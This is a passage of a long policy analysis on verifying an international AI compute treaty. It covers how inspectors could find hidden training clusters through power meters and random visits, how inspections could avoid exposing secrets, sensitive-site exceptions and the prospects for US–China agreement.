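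The way utilities look for theft might be a better model. Endesa, a Spanish electricity company, carried out about 428,000 fraud inspections in 2024 and found 71,000 cases, according to figures Parshall collected. Utility technicians could also do many of the first checks for AI clusters, although searching a factory for two servers takes longer than examining a meter.

Inspectors may also not need a 95 percent chance of catching a cheater. If the penalty for cheating equals the gain, a 50 percent chance is enough to deter it, and that would take only about 620 visits a year for a 10²⁶ run and 6,100 for a 10²⁵ run. Parshall cautions that someone who expects a frontier model to be extremely valuable would accept a higher risk of getting caught, so inspectors should aim for a higher chance of detection in that case.

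### What the visit counts leave out

The counts hold only if inspectors who enter the right building always find the cluster. If they find it only half the time, they need about twice as many visits when a run has many sites, and more than twice as many when it has only one or two.

These estimates also depend on meter data exposing every cluster that uses more than a fifth of its host's power. Parshall tested a very simple screen that flags a customer whose monthly consumption rises by at least 20 percent and stays up for six months. It missed 17 to 26 percent of simulated clusters, which would roughly double the number of random visits needed. If inspectors also failed to find the cluster on half of their visits to the right building, they would need about four times the original number of visits, or some 10,000 a year for a 10²⁶ run.

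The screen would also produce false alarms, since it flagged 17 of 804 real meters to which Parshall had added no cluster. The United States has about 1.2 million accounts that use enough power to run 16 H100s, so at that rate the screen would flag about 26,000 innocent customers. Some could explain their power use over the phone, perhaps by citing a new production line, but checking the rest could easily take more work than the random visits. A stricter version gave fewer false alarms but missed about half of the clusters the simple one caught.

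Faster measurements might eventually help. Parshall added recorded power use from real training jobs to readings from two campus grids, to see whether the regular rhythm of training would be visible outside the building. The rhythm was visible in every hour in some cases and disappeared in others, depending on how the cluster was wired and how far away the meter was. Parshall set the detector to allow about one false alarm a day on each line, which would mean six million a month across the roughly 200,000 local distribution lines in the United States.

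The count of suitable buildings covers only the United States, and much of the data dates from 2018. A small country such as Fir, which uses roughly a thousandth as much electricity, would be easier to search. If Fir had suitable buildings in proportion to its electricity use, it would have about 235, and four random visits would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one site in a 131-site network. A similar chance of finding a site in a 13-site network would take about 50 visits.

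Parshall also omits clusters that generate their own electricity. A small one would leave much less evidence of fuel deliveries than the large sites considered earlier.

### The privacy and legal costs

About 85 percent of American commercial meters are smart meters that can record consumption every hour or every 15 minutes. These records can show when a business is open, whether it has added a shift and when its machines are idle. A foreign inspectorate with every customer's data would have a detailed picture of a country's industry, and perhaps of its military suppliers.

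Parshall does not try to settle the legal questions, but notes that the US Constitution protects businesses less strongly than homes against searches. Officials can sometimes use administrative warrants, which let an agency inspect a business chosen by neutral criteria without evidence against it. The treaty would have to rely heavily on such inspections, because only about three of the 5,300 visits in the 10²⁶ example would be expected to reach a hidden site, and nearly all the others would disturb innocent businesses.

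A dispute in Sacramento shows how such monitoring can expand. On 90 occasions, the city's electric utility gave police lists of customers whose heavy electricity use suggested they might be growing cannabis. According to court filings in a lawsuit over the practice, the threshold for being listed fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023, about three times an average household's use. A treaty could guard against this by forbidding other uses of the data and excluding homes. Utilities could also run the screen themselves and give inspectors only the addresses it flags, but this works only if the inspectors trust the utilities.

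### If the government is hiding the sites

Parshall's conclusions apply only when the violator is a private group whose government wants to catch it, and inspectors can trust the grid data. A government that was itself the violator could falsify its utilities' records or keep inspectors out of its military bases. It also wouldn't need to hide chips in 131 buildings owned by other people if it had one large building of its own, so the visit counts would mean very little. Barnett points out that even an honest government could have trouble proving to its rivals that it has no untracked chips at sensitive military sites.

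Inspectors would have to rely more on people. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices. Interviews work only if some accomplices can't lie convincingly. Better lie detection might help, though governments could abuse it. National intelligence agencies could also look for the sites, but third countries struggle to check their reports.

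These methods would probably work better against a private network than against a government. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip site needs about one hands-on repair a year, enough to occupy one or two technicians across 131 sites. The hosts, electricians and internet installers might also notice something unusual. If 300 people knew enough to be suspicious and each had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95 percent. If a government used one guarded building and only 30 people knew, the chance would fall to 26 percent, even if each person were just as likely to report it.

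Records of who holds each chip are the other main source of evidence. The 131 sites would need about 2,100 H100s, or one in every 10,000 of the world's H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. National totals are far too imprecise to reveal a gap that small, so inspectors would need to track individual chips. Barnett expects tracking to be considerably easier for new chips than for chips already sold. Smuggled chips may have no formal records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider roughly one million H100-equivalents unaccounted for, which would be enough for nearly 500 such networks.

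### Remedies

The cheapest remedy is the register of small chip sales suggested earlier. It would also solve a legal problem with Parshall's approach. Under the MIRI draft, 16 unregistered H100s are not in themselves a violation, so inspectors who found them in a factory would still have to prove that the chips were being used together with others elsewhere. If owners had to register every chip and report its location, the unregistered cluster would itself be a violation. A register would also show when related companies kept buying two servers at a time. It would do little about chips sold or smuggled before it began.

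Drafters could also include the memory limit discussed earlier. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that a violator training a 10²⁵ FLOP model would then need about five times as many sites and pay about 50 percent more. Parshall, using a modified version of Rahman's simulator and different hardware, finds that the number of sites for a run of that size rises only from 13 to 15. For a 10²⁷ FLOP run, Parshall finds that it rises from about 1,300 to almost 34,000, which would make the plan practically impossible. A memory limit is still worth including because it burdens ordinary users little, but by Parshall's estimates it helps least with the small runs that are hardest to find.

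Limits on the speed of connections between machines look weaker. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a warning by Al Ramiah and colleagues that such limits are of "increasingly questionable" usefulness, because training can now work with much slower connections. The same survey reports Mueller's broader objection that controlling AI computing would require total control of distributed computing, which is unrealistic at best. This objection is much weaker against a treaty that tracks specialized chips from a few factories than against one that tries to control ordinary computers and networks. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers, but thinks skilled violators might evade detection.

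Moving small clusters into shared, monitored buildings, as the MIRI draft proposes, would leave few legitimate AI servers in ordinary offices and factories, so any that inspectors found there would rarely belong to an innocent research group. However, only honest owners would move their chips, and they would bear the cost. It seems reasonable to start with registration and require consolidation only if inspectors keep finding unregistered clusters.

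Lowering the declaration threshold is the least attractive remedy. If the threshold were 8 chips instead of 16, a violator would need about twice as many sites, but each would draw only 13 kilowatts and could be in many more buildings. Newer chips need less power for the same capacity. An air-cooled server equivalent to about 18 H100s needs only about 18 kilowatts, including cooling. A single H100 with cooling uses 1.6 kilowatts, barely more than an average American home. If better algorithms pushed the threshold toward one chip within a few years, as the faster estimates imply, electricity meters would no longer be useful, and inspectors would depend almost entirely on chip records and informants.

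## Inspecting the largest facilities without exposing their secrets

Nobody needs an informant to find the largest AI data centers. They show up in satellite pictures, and a treaty that follows capacity would send most of its instruments and inspectors to them. But these buildings also hold the developers' best models and newest training methods, and some of them may do military work. An inspector who only wants to know whether a site obeys the rules could learn a great deal else:

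| Secret | How an inspection could reveal it | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | Chip counts and network plans | Estimate how fast the country could train its next model |
| Training methods | Code, job logs and patterns of chip use | Copy them without paying for the research |
| Model weights | Access to storage, or copies made for testing | Run the model without training it |
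| Customers | Network records and job logs | Find out who depends on the site |
| Military work | Rooms closed to inspectors, or bursts of use during a crisis | Guess what the armed forces are preparing |
| Physical weak points | Visits to power and cooling equipment | Plan sabotage or an attack |

Some of these secrets are much easier to carry away than others. The weights of a leading model fill about a terabyte. If a treaty let only one megabyte of inspection data leave a site each day, copying the weights that way would take more than 2,700 years. A new training method might fit on one page, so the same limit would not protect it, and an inspector could memorize it.

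The MIRI draft's ban on taking storage devices out of a site would help protect weights. But under Scher and colleagues' draft, the treaty body could also request copies of newly trained models, and it would share information about declared runs with the United States and China. Models trained within the draft's limits would be fairly small. Frontier models trained before the treaty would be worth much more, and they would still be running on the monitored chips.

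### Why access can make a deal impossible

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the risk of inspections exposing secrets is the main obstacle to arms control. Rivals could often save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why they rarely agree, because a state could let the other side inspect.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal has to meet two conditions. The inspecting state must have a high enough chance of detecting cheating to deter it. What that state learns must also not give it so large a military advantage that it would do better to break the deal and use it. If the access needed to deter cheating would give the inspecting state that large an advantage, no deal will hold, even one that would leave both states better off.

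Suppose, as in Gan's example, that a country needs about a 32 percent chance of catching its rival to deter it from cheating. Remote checks reveal little but give only a 20 percent chance. Instruments inside the hall raise that to 60 percent, but they also show which transformers a saboteur would have to destroy, so they are too dangerous for the rival to accept. Negotiators would have to find a method that detects enough cheating without revealing so much, and there may not be one.

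Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspections would expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

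Historical cases like these can't isolate a single cause, and earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks are hard to satisfy because the other side refuses the access they demand. They also found a few deals that included inspections, and in those both sides thought access posed a fairly mild danger. The INF Treaty seems to fit, since inspectors at the factory gates could check what left the plant without going inside.

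According to Harack and colleagues, the severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, how much irrelevant information a check reveals, and how much the rival can already find out by itself. Treaty drafters can choose checks that reveal less irrelevant information, but they can't make the information less sensitive, and a rival can't learn from satellites what a data center computes.

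### Better analysis helps inspectors and spies

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this argument to AI. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines a US–China agreement much milder than MIRI's. Each country could train models of any size, but would have to declare large runs in advance and let the other monitor them.

Daley draws on Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) to place AI data centers between missile silos and biotechnology. A silo is easy to see and has one purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain unrelated trade secrets. A training cluster is as easy to see as a silo, but it has a mix of uses, as a fermenter does.

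Software that is better at finding a forbidden training run is also better at finding other things, so Daley thinks the common hope that better technology will let inspectors learn more about compliance while intruding less is only half true. A series of routine compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts could combine either with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. They could also store the data and analyze it again years later with better AI, so a state has to consider what its rival might eventually learn from it.

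In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 chip. Their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy from five-second recordings, even for models it had not seen before. But they also cite studies in which attackers used physical signals from hardware to recover a model's design and weights or to reconstruct users' text. An inspectorate that installed such probes to detect training would therefore be collecting the kind of data that spies could use to steal these secrets.

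The same experiment suggests a partial remedy. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the current about 10 million times a second, but their program did almost as well with only one reading in 256. A treaty could therefore require probes that physically cannot record more detail than the check needs. Before anyone relied on this, researchers would have to test whether the coarser recordings still reveal a model's design.

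In Daley's account, these problems make each other worse. When a state restricts access because it fears spying, its rival becomes less sure that the state is complying. Politicians in the rival state then demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not seismologists' calculations. The two sides never agreed on a complete ban.

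Daley's main proposal is "filterability", meaning the inspected state can check for itself what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, rather than trusting inspectors to ignore what they shouldn't see. Daley mentions recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a whole treaty could achieve this against a determined state.

The risk that better analysis will later reveal secrets is greatest for raw data, such as power readings and network traffic. The risk is lower if equipment at the site reduces the data to a yes or no before anything leaves, because later software will have much less to analyze. Inspectors could also receive routine results after a delay, since last year's schedule of experiments is less useful to a rival than this week's. Alarms would still have to go out immediately, because a large cluster could finish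 a banned run before a delayed report arrived.

### Five ways to limit what inspectors see

| Method | What inspectors see | What stays hidden | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors outside the hall | Total power use and its rhythm | Code, weights and customers | Meters exist; detection of training tested in simulation |
| Managed access | Selected equipment and records | Whatever the operator may cover or switch off | Usable now |
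| Special hardware and a joint data center | Coded records, then test results | Code, data and weights | Designs only |
| Supervised re-runs | Whether repeated work matches the record | Code and weights, if the re-run is sealed | Tested on small models |
| On-chip attestation | A signed statement about what the chip ran | Code, data and weights | Basic versions on sale; secure ones years away |

A power meter outside the hall reveals the least, but it can't show how large a training run is. Inspectors might therefore want sensors closer to the chips. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a current monitor that needs no examples of forbidden work. Inspectors record a chip's current while it does its permitted jobs, and the monitor raises an alarm when the current stops resembling the recording. On a single H200 running a small model, it caught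 all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of testing, with a median delay of three seconds.

The monitor also gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, although inspectors could ignore any that didn't affect many chips at once. A more serious weakness is that the method relies on a recording, and Kimpson found that if the operator corrupts it, the monitor can miss training without any sign that something is wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and repeat it whenever the permitted work changed, and they would learn from each repeat that the operator was doing something new.

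Managed access limits what inspectors see. During a challenge inspection, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, and inspectors may be asked to choose at random which buildings to enter. A state that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern in another way. In a data center, inspectors could choose a random sample of servers, and the operator's technicians could open those and cover the rest. This would work well for counting chips but badly for checking what the chips compute, because inspectors would need to examine computers like those the convention lets a state log off.

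When inspectors review the code and data for a training run, the MIRI draft requires supervision, a log of what they open and protections against copying. The log would help in investigating a leak, but managed access still protects weights much better than ideas.

### A data center that neither side can read

Harack and colleagues propose a scheme in which no foreign inspector has to see the secrets at all. One version works like this:

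1. Devices on the data center's network cables turn the traffic into short codes called commitments. A commitment doesn't reveal the data, but it would no longer match if the operator changed the data later.
2. Inspectors store the commitments and choose some of them to check.
3. The operator sends the original data, encrypted, to a neutral data center that both sides have built and guard together.
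4. The neutral data center confirms that the data match the commitments, tests whether the work followed the rules, and releases only the results.

The devices have one narrow purpose, so they can be much simpler than AI chips. Older chip factories could make them, possibly with both countries taking part, and each side could examine them. By contrast, nobody can check the whole structure of a leading AI chip without destroying it.

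*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for such a device at the boundary between a data center and the outside world. A splitter in the optical cable gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that the inspectors receive only codes. This comes close to Daley's filterability. Random checks would be enough, as with job logs. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one false record.

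The scheme would fail if the data center had an unmonitored connection, and this device alone would not reveal forbidden work whose results stayed inside. The neutral data center would also be a very tempting target because it would receive both countries' secrets. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues thought focused work might produce devices of this general kind in as little as several months, but they had many unanswered questions about the cost and difficulty of using them on a large scale. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, but nobody had built one as of their June 2026 paper.

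### Repeating the work and trusting the chip

Re-running a declared job can expose it to whoever controls the computer, so Baker and colleagues suggest using small clusters that both sides can physically secure. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to reveal less of the job and re-run less of it. The operator commits to records of a model's intermediate states during training. The checker then picks a few layers and training steps, and a sealed area of a processor re-runs only those.

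*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick fingerprints of a model's behavior with occasional re-runs, which adds little work for the developer. Liu and Sharma tested this on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, while the largest open models have around a trillion. They wanted to help scientists trust each other's results, which is an easier problem than catching a government that is cheating. A successful re-run would also not rule out other work on the same chips.

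With on-chip attestation, the chip signs a statement about the software it is running. Nvidia's H100 already has a basic version, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, says attestation good enough for a treaty still needs research. It cites a 2025 report that attestation on AI chips did not yet cover jobs running on several chips at once, which includes every frontier training run. It also cites the security holes researchers repeatedly found in Intel's SGX, an earlier system for sealing off part of a processor. *OVIG* (2026), a study of how to verify training, calls hardware attestation "an important but incomplete trust boundary".

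Owners have their own reason to worry about new on-chip mechanisms because, as Harack and colleagues note, it may be extremely difficult to prove that a mechanism has no hidden second purpose. A country that buys foreign chips would have to accept that risk in its most important data centers.

The usual readiness estimate comes from a 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues. Scher and colleagues cite it for an estimate of two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a capable state cheating in secret, with less secure versions possible in months. They knew of no significant progress by November 2025, so they counted the two to five years from that date. They estimate that adding the mechanisms to existing chips would take another one or two years, and that replacing the chips might take four. If serious work had begun immediately, secure chips would be in widespread use between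 late 2028 and late 2034. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives 18 months to four years for development and another four years for deployment, but it takes its figures from the same 2024 report, so its estimate is not independent.

### The exception for sensitive sites

Article VII, paragraph 5 of the MIRI draft lets the treaty body inspect some sites differently, depending on how likely they are to do AI work and how sensitive they are for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated instruments, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security rules for those who enter. It would still have to show that it was not training forbidden models.

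Scher and colleagues expect that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centers, and they hope the exception will make the agreement easier to accept. They admit that the exception could hurt the agreement if states see it as unfair.

There is a good case for the exception in principle. Giving inspectors less access need not weaken the checks, since an instrument that runs all day may catch more than an inspector who visits four times a year. The exception applies to sites rather than countries, so a small state could use it for its own military cluster. The draft also still requires owners at sensitive sites to switch off chips whose work nobody can verify.

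The exception would mostly benefit the strongest states, because they are likely to have the most military computing. The United States and China could also use their vetoes to protect their own sites. The most serious problem is that the automated tools meant to replace human inspectors are not ready. Scher and colleagues themselves say that current technology would probably require either continuous on-site monitoring or switching the chips off. In December 2026, a military data center with fewer foreign inspectors would therefore be inspected less strictly, even if the drafters did not intend this.

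Limiting how many chips a country can place under the exception would not solve this. If the limit were 5 percent of declared capacity, Alder, with 4 million H100-equivalents, could exempt 200,000. On MIRI's assumptions about speed, these could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days. Cedar could exempt 2,500, which would take about 15 months to complete the same run. A fixed number of chips for every country would be fairer, but even 10,000 chips would need little more than a day to finish a run that MIRI would ban.

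Hiding a site's location is easier to justify than weakening the checks. Harack and colleagues suggest studying containerized data centers. After inspectors had verified them and set up monitoring, a state could move them to undisclosed places, where they would be harder to attack. But if a rival's satellite found one, it might look just like an undeclared cluster, and the owner might have to confirm its location to clear up the suspicion.

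A better rule would hold every site to the same detection standard and let the owner choose how to meet it. For instance, any method might need a 90 percent chance of detecting a banned run before it finished. A military that wanted no foreign visitors could pay for instruments that met this standard. Both sides would first have to test how well the instruments detected training and how much else they revealed. Until then, the military would have to admit inspectors or switch the chips off. The treaty would also have to stop the United States and China from vetoing a finding that one of their own sites had failed.

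## Whether the United States and China would accept the heaviest inspections

The United States and China would both have to agree to remove that veto, and they would find it hardest to accept. According to Epoch AI's 2026 figures, the United States has about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power, or roughly 14.5 million H100-equivalents, and China has about 10 percent, or 2 million. In the illustrative levels, permanent instruments begin at 10,000 H100-equivalents. If all the world's AI chips were divided into halls of exactly that size, about 1,450 halls would be in the United States, 200 in China and 360 elsewhere. Many real sites are much larger, so the true counts would be lower, but most of the heavily inspected sites would still be American or Chinese.

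### Where the talks stand

Trump and Xi agreed to an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September, during trade talks that also covered tariff cuts, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

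Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. Both commit the governments to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by November, and set up the channel. They differ only in that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Neither passage mentions inspection. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, as saying the summit had brought "no specific new AI developments".

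On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, officials had still not explained publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

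When the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as Bessent described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the closest they have come to a substantive rule, but inspectors would find it very hard to check, because counting the chips in a data center can't show who approved a missile launch. Harack and colleagues also expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons.

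In these announcements, neither government offered to admit the other's inspectors. In Shenzhen, Trump also spoke against global regulation that could stifle AI. Xi called for coordination to prevent security risks, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

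Earlier American statements did not amount to an offer either. In 2025, an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks of frontier AI became intolerable. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* treats this as a problem that verification could help solve. In September 2025, Trump promised the UN General Assembly an AI system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, but this would not open American AI to inspection.

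China has spoken more favorably of international rules than the United States has, but it has been hardly more specific about how compliance would be checked. It could support rules and still refuse foreign inspections. Its arms-control white paper of November 2025 calls for weapon systems to stay under human control, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's 2025 offer to help formulate robust rules within the UN framework.

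Britain hopes to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to win support for a "Manchester Compact". The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The independent checks could eventually become inspections. But Trump rejects the global AI rules that Prime Minister Andy Burnham is seeking, as Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment': Burnham's UN speech on AI*, so a text that the United States would sign may contain little about verification.

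### Why each government might refuse

A government that expects to stay ahead has less to gain from limits than its rivals do. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent said in May he did not think there would be talks with China on AI if China were leading. In November, he called the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Scher and colleagues list losing that lead as a drawback of the MIRI draft, along with leaks of sensitive information and losses to industry.

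Gan's illustrative payoffs indicate roughly how confident a leading country would have to be to refuse. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful advance 3.2 and an open race 1.0. Suppose a country that races gets 3.2 if its lead lasts and 1.0 if it doesn't. Racing is the better choice only if the lead has more than about a 68 percent chance of lasting. If inspections expose secrets worth 0.5, restraint is worth only 2.0, and the threshold falls to about 45 percent. Better protection for secrets would therefore make even a fairly confident leading country more willing to sign.

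Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Most people would not call that a lasting lead, but an official who expects AI systems to take over AI research soon may believe that six months would decide the contest, and would be very hard to persuade.

China has different reasons to refuse, because inspections would expose a weaker position. It has long declined to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. A chip register would similarly reveal how many chips China has and how good its own designs are. It would let Washington check Bessent's belief that Chinese chip makers are "probably many years behind".

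The register would also include smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's median estimate made up about a third of China's total at the end of 2025. Their serial numbers could lead American investigators to the people who sold them. China would probably want an amnesty before declaring them, but Washington is tightening its export controls. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centers. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after the leaders met.

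China also has reason to distrust inspections based on American intelligence. In 1993, the United States accused the Chinese cargo ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a weeks-long standoff, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port with American experts present and found none. The United States did not apologize. Visits to undeclared sites based on secret tips, as suggested earlier, would raise the same suspicion in Beijing unless a country that supplied a false tip faced some consequence.

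### How the United States limited chemical weapons inspections

The United States has already accepted an inspection treaty and then narrowed it at home. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, but attached 28 conditions. One barred any sample collected by inspectors in the United States from going to a laboratory abroad. The implementing act of 1998 then let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, a right the convention does not contain.

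Congress also protected private owners by requiring the government to get a warrant if the owner of a site refuses entry. For a challenge inspection, the government must show probable cause, as in a criminal search. Such a rule would greatly affect AI inspections because companies own most of the large American data centers. An unexplained rise in power use might justify a visit under the treaty but not be enough for an American judge to issue a warrant.

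Some of the methods for protecting secrets would face similar objections. The Senate would not let chemical samples leave the country, and it might not let a company's training data go to a data center run jointly with China, even in encrypted form. It might more readily approve a neutral data center on American soil, but China would trust that less. Drafters should settle these questions before countries sign the treaty, because an exception that one country adds afterwards gives every other country an excuse to add its own.

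A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. The INF Treaty passed by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, while a treaty banning all nuclear tests failed by 48 to 51 in 1999. Support from industry can help. American chemical manufacturers backed the Chemical Weapons Convention and helped negotiators design inspections that would protect trade secrets.

AI developers have not gone that far, though in July 2026 some asked for government support for tools to pace AI development. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, people building verification tools need companies and governments to decide which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim. A company that wants the option of a coordinated slowdown has a reason to help choose them, but it might still object to Chinese inspectors in its buildings.

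### Rivals that did open their sites

Governments have overcome objections like these before, though sometimes it took decades. In the test-ban talks of early 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year, down from about 20, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three, up from none. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had hinted that about three would be enough, and felt deceived when the United States asked for more. He considered even three a political concession, because Soviet officials maintained that distant seismographs could detect the tests. The two sides could not agree on a number because they disagreed about whether inspections were necessary at all.

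In 1987, the Soviet Union agreed to far more under the INF Treaty. Each side could keep resident inspectors at the factory gates and make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. The United States had earlier demanded the right to inspect almost anywhere. When the Soviet Union showed that it might agree, Washington scaled back the demand, partly because its intelligence agencies and defense contractors did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings. So an American demand for strict AI inspections would not prove that the United States would accept them.

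New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year from 2011. Inspectors made 328 visits in total and continued working after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Permanent instruments might have kept some checks going during the pandemic, but they would not have resolved the political dispute that followed.

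Nothing has replaced New START. According to the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026), Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met for more than an hour in Shenzhen, but EconoTimes reported that their declaration contained no new arms-control agreement.

China also has some experience of inspections. *local detours on a narrow path*, an online forum post, suggests that China's civil nuclear industry could be a precedent for AI, since IAEA inspectors work there alongside Chinese regulators. Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty also visit Chinese plants. But these are international officials visiting mostly civilian sites. China has never let American inspectors count its nuclear weapons, and doing so would be a large step beyond the inspections it accepts now.

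Washington may also come to have more reason to want inspections. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is allowed to buy under license, because it wants to build up its own supply. American investigators can trace Nvidia chips through company and export records, but they have no such records for chips that China makes and installs itself. As China buys fewer American chips, the United States will know less about Chinese capacity unless it has access to China's factories and data centers.

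### Equal visits or equal chances

New START gave both countries the same number of visits, which was easy to justify because their deployed arsenals were about the same size. American AI capacity is about seven times China's. Suppose all of it sits in sites with 50,000 chips each, so that the United States has 290 sites and China has 40. The table compares two ways to divide 36 random visits:

| Rule | Visits to the United States | Visits to China | Chance that a given American site gets a visit | Chance that a given Chinese site gets a visit |
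|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 18 | 18 | 6% | 45% |
| In proportion to chips | 32 | 4 | 11% | 10% |

China could reasonably object to the first rule, because American inspectors would soon see most of its large sites, while Chinese inspectors would see few of America's. The second rule ties visits to capacity, but an American president would have to explain to the Senate why the United States should receive eight Chinese visits for each one it makes.

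Permanent instruments would largely avoid this argument. If every site above 10,000 chips had them, no site would go unmonitored because its country's visits had run out. The United States would host more equipment, but the same rule would apply to every large site, wherever it was. The treaty could then give both countries the same small number of challenge inspections, perhaps five a year, to use at the sites they found most suspicious.

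### What the vetoes buy

The MIRI draft's vetoes and approval powers are meant to make heavy inspection acceptable to the two most inspected countries. Scher and colleagues argue that decision-making power should reflect geopolitical realities, and that an agreement is easier to change if fewer countries must agree. They would let the Executive Council expand later.

A country that built up as many chips as China would therefore get the same inspections as China but no vote, unless the existing members let it into the Council.

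Older treaties make challenge inspections harder for one country to stop:

| Agreement | What a challenge inspection needs | Can one council member block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours | No |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996, not in force) | 30 votes in favor on a 51-member council | No |
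| MIRI draft | Consensus in the Council, initially the United States and China | Yes |

The middle rule was a compromise between the United States and China in the test-ban talks. The United States wanted inspections to be easy to start, while China wanted them to require broad approval first and objected to relying on other countries' intelligence. Both signed the treaty, but neither has ratified it. The negotiations show that China can accept, at least on paper, a rule under which other countries could outvote it.

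A veto is probably worth less to the two governments than it seems, because nobody could force inspectors into an American or Chinese data center anyway. Without a veto, a government could still refuse a visit, but only by openly breaking the treaty. The veto mainly spares it that embarrassment by making the refusal legal, but this also deprives the other side of the clear warning that a violation would give.

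Drafters could keep the vetoes for decisions about thresholds, budgets and new members, but reverse the rule for inspections. If the chemical weapons rule applied to a council of two, a challenge inspection would go ahead unless both countries voted against it, and the one that had requested it presumably would not. With the limit of five a year, each power could inspect the other without subjecting it to endless visits. This might lose the treaty some votes in the Senate and some support in Beijing. But if either country refuses to sign unless it can block every challenge inspection at home, the other would be unwise to rely on the treaty.

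### What other countries would be asked to accept

The vetoes are worse for every other country. A developer in Birch, the second-largest holder of chips in the earlier example, would need permission for a medium-sized training run from the American and Chinese governments, whose companies might compete with it. Birch would have no comparable power over American or Chinese developers.

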